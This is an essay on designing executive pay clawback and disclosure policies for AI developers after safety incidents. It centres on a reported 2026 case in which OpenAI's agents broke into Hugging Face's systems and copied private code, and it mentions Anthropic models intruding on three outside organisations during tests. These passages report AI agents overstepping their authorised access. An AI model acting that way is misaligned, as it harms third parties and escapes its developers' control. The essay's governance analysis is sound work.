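OpenAI has already suggested suitable wording for a fixed trigger. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to make developers monitor models in training or testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information". The Hugging Face breach meets that description because OpenAI's agents copied private code. The victim can also certify the event, since Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

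### What the reports do not establish about fault

The published reports do not show that any OpenAI executive was at fault. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for handling the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report, published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have". A pay committee would care about the difference, because "should" comes much closer to admitting carelessness.

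Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several warnings and failing to act on them. The article criticises OpenAI as an organisation but does not establish what any particular executive knew.

METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour but agreed not to investigate whether OpenAI had responded properly. They studied the period from 7 to 13 July according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), or from 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local. Neither period includes May, when the first signs appeared.

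A committee deciding on pay would need a wider investigation to establish who decided to run the tests without the monitoring, whether any executive learned of the observations in May, and who approved the restart. The recovery policy should promise in advance that investigators will have access to this information, because executives will have reasons to restrict it after an incident.

### The same executive under three policies

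Suppose an AI developer has a similar breach 18 months after it granted its head of research $12 million in RSUs. The shares vest in 16 quarterly installments of $750,000. Six installments, worth $4.5 million, have vested, and the other $7.5 million has not. The company has also paid her a $1 million bonus, and its share price has not changed.

| Policy | Calculation | Amount recovered |
|---|---|---|
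| Fixed trigger that takes half of her bonus and unvested RSUs | 50 percent of $8.5 million | $4.25 million |
| Discretion over all $13 million | The board decides | Anything from nothing to $13 million |
| Mandatory review with a 25 percent floor on her bonus and unvested RSUs | At least 25 percent of $8.5 million | At least $2.125 million |

Discretion allows the largest recovery, $13 million, but to reach it the board would have to recover shares she may already have sold. To match the fixed trigger, the board would have to take about 33 percent of her pay on average. The reluctant board in the earlier early-release example took 12.5 percent on average, which here would be $1.625 million, or $500,000 less than the floor.

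The fixed trigger is the most predictable, but it takes $4.25 million whether she ignored a warning or never received one. The floor has the same problem on a smaller scale. After a breach like the one at OpenAI, she would lose at least $2.125 million even if investigators found that she had done nothing wrong. The argument for taking the money anyway is that she runs the research that created the danger, and that a board allowed to recover nothing will often do so. Someone who thinks that only fault justifies a penalty should prefer a mandatory review with no floor.

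A floor might also become the usual result, because a committee that wants to avoid a difficult argument could recover exactly 25 percent every time, even from an executive who deserved to lose everything. No evidence shows that 25 percent is better than 15 or 40.

The amount also depends heavily on when the incident happens, because the unvested part of the award shrinks every quarter.

| Incident | Unvested RSUs | Fixed trigger recovers | Floor recovers at least |
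|---|---|---|---|
| Month 18 | $7.5 million | $4.25 million | $2.125 million |
| Month 30 | $4.5 million | $2.75 million | $1.375 million |
| Month 42 | $1.5 million | $1.25 million | $0.625 million |
| Month 48 | None | $0.5 million | $0.25 million |

New awards each year would partly offset this decline. The company could also calculate the loss on the full $13 million and take it from unvested shares first. A 25 percent floor at month 42 would then be $3.25 million, but $1.75 million of that would have to come from pay she had already received, unless the company was holding her vested shares in escrow.

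The amounts in the month 30 row would also apply if the incident happened in month 18 and the committee spent a year investigating without freezing her awards. The policy should therefore stop vesting on the day someone certifies the event and calculate the loss on what she held that day. She will object that a long investigation would then withhold shares she may deserve. Limiting the freeze to, say, 12 months would protect her, but the committee might have to decide before it knew everything.

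### A draft policy

The draft below sets a fixed loss when the trigger is an executive's own conduct, and a mandatory review when it is a harm or a disputed breach. Each percentage applies to the bonus for the year of the event and to the RSUs still unvested when it occurs.

| Event | Who certifies it | Minimum loss | For the head of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's AI breaks into another organisation's systems and obtains confidential information | The other organisation or the auditor | 25 percent, after a review | $2.125 million |
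| A critical safety incident, as the policy defines it | The auditor | 25 percent, after a review | $2.125 million |
| A material breach of the safety framework | The auditor or a court | None, but the board must review the case | Nothing or more |
| An executive overrides a required pause without approval | The auditor, from the logs | 50 percent | $4.25 million |
| An executive knowingly hides or misreports an incident | Independent directors, after an investigation | 100 percent | $8.5 million |

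Four further terms complete it:

- The 25 percent floor applies only to executives with authority over training, testing or release, whom the policy lists by role. The board must review the others but can take nothing from them.
- The committee may take more than the minimum, including vested shares, if it finds that an executive was at fault.
- The company collects from unvested RSUs first. This avoids most of the trouble with tax and with California's wage law. For the head of research, it would cancel $2.125 million of RSUs and leave her cash bonus alone.
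- The board needs a shareholder vote to weaken the policy, and no change affects an event that has already happened.

The policy will sometimes list the wrong roles. A finance chief who refused to pay for better monitoring might have contributed more to a breach than the head of research, but the floor would not apply to him. The committee could still recover pay from him if it found him at fault. A shareholder vote also gives little protection at a company whose founders control the votes.

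The first trigger may apply too often. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. If the head of research lost a quarter of her remaining pay for each of three such intrusions, she would lose about $4.9 million, more than she would for deliberately overriding a pause. The policy should treat intrusions with a common cause as one event. It could also exclude minor intrusions, though the developer and its victim may disagree about what is minor.

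The draft policy covers framework breaches of very different seriousness, from publishing a report a week late to skipping a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. A review with no minimum recovery suits that range, but it also gives the board its easiest way to recover nothing.

### Protection for prompt reporting

Suppose the head of research is the first to learn of an intrusion, and would lose $2.125 million whether she reported it or someone else discovered it later. If she cared only about money, she would be better off hiding it whenever there was a chance that nobody would find out.

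Under the draft's penalty for concealment, however, hiding the intrusion would cost her $8.5 million if someone discovered it, so she would gain by hiding it only if she thought the chance of discovery was below 25 percent. If the policy also halved the floor for anyone who reported an incident within 48 hours of learning of it, reporting would cost her about $1.06 million, and she would gain by hiding the intrusion only if she thought the chance of discovery was below 12.5 percent.

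Each executive's time limit has to start when she learns of the incident, or she could lose pay because a junior team failed to tell her. But starting the limit then would give executives a reason to avoid hearing bad news. A separate limit for the company, starting when any team responsible for incidents learns the basic facts, would reduce that problem. If the company missed its limit, that would lead to a review of why the information did not reach the executives.

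A reduction for prompt reporting may let off an executive who caused the incident, so it should lower only the minimum recovery, and the committee should remain free to recover more if the executive was at fault. Because this makes the protection less certain, a nervous executive might still say nothing. To encourage reporting, the company could promise never to use a prompt report as evidence of fault, while still relying on what investigators found elsewhere.

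### Whether to cover safety staff

It would be a mistake for an AI developer to take pay from the engineers who monitor its models, as it might if it copied the British bank rules, which also cover people who should have known of a failure. On 27 June, on-call staff looked into an alert and gave advice that now looks wrong. If such advice could cost them their shares, some would recommend stopping everything, and others would avoid the on-call rota. Safety engineers might also write fewer warnings, since each one would prove that they had known of a danger.

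California law is another reason for caution. SB 53 prohibits a developer from retaliating against employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain dangers or violations. If an employee shows that her report contributed to a decision to punish her, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same even without the report. A company that cancelled a safety engineer's RSUs soon after she contacted the Attorney General would find this very hard to prove.

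Late amendments to the bill also reduced the number of people that protection covers, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The November recommendations would extend the protection to contractors and former employees. A recovery policy could do so immediately by barring the company from recovering pay because of anyone's good-faith report.

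The draft would cover people who can approve a release, waive a test or restart work after a pause, whatever their job titles, and leave out those who only advise. Both groups would lose pay for knowingly falsifying a safety report. Exempting everyone with "safety" in their job title would go too far, because a head of safety who can approve a release or a restart has as much power over the risk as the head of research. If only the head of research could lose pay, other executives might press the head of safety to sign whatever they wanted.

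A head of safety with a veto and $7.5 million of unvested shares may become too cautious, and the company may have to accept some unnecessary delays. It may also struggle to hire for the job, since the draft would take a quarter of her unvested pay after a serious incident even if she had argued against the release. The policy should let the committee waive the floor for anyone who formally objected to the decision beforehand. It would then need to discourage executives from objecting to everything as a precaution, perhaps by requiring each objection to propose a specific change.

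### A disclosure form that reports refusals

The developer would publish the form once a year, including in years when it recovered nothing. The entries below continue the invented example.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Events that required a review | One: agents broke into another company's systems |
| Who certified it | The other company, six days after the intrusion |
| Awards frozen | The same day |
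| Executives reviewed | Head of research, head of safety, finance chief |
| Pay within reach | $8.5 million for the head of research |
| Amount recovered | $2.125 million from the head of research, all from unvested RSUs |
| Executives who lost nothing, and why | Head of safety: formally objected to the test. Finance chief: no authority over testing and no fault found |
| Reasons for the amount | No finding of fault, so the committee applied the floor |
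| Directors who took no part | One, who had approved the testing plan |
| Optional recoveries considered and rejected | One: taking vested shares from the head of research |
| Information withheld, and why | Technical details that could help an attacker |

If no event required a review, the company would have to say so. Readers could then check the statement against news reports and ask why a well-known incident was missing. A developer without listed shares, such as OpenAI, could publish the form on its website.

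The company's lawyers will probably object most strongly to publishing the reasons, because people suing over the incident could quote them. An exception as broad as Equifax's would let the committee withhold the whole form after almost any serious incident. A narrower exception would let the committee delay only the reasons until the lawsuits ended, and it would still publish the event, the people reviewed and the amounts on time.

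Security is a better reason for withholding information. SB 53 lets developers remove sensitive material from the documents it requires them to publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The form could follow the same rule. The developer could also use it to publish more about incidents than the state will, since the public records exemption covers reports the state holds and does not appear to stop a developer from publishing its own account. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and this form would supply little of it.

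Executives may object to being named when the committee has cleared them. The form could give only the role for anyone whose pay the company doesn't already report individually. That would do little to conceal the identity of a head of research, because people in the industry would know who held the job.
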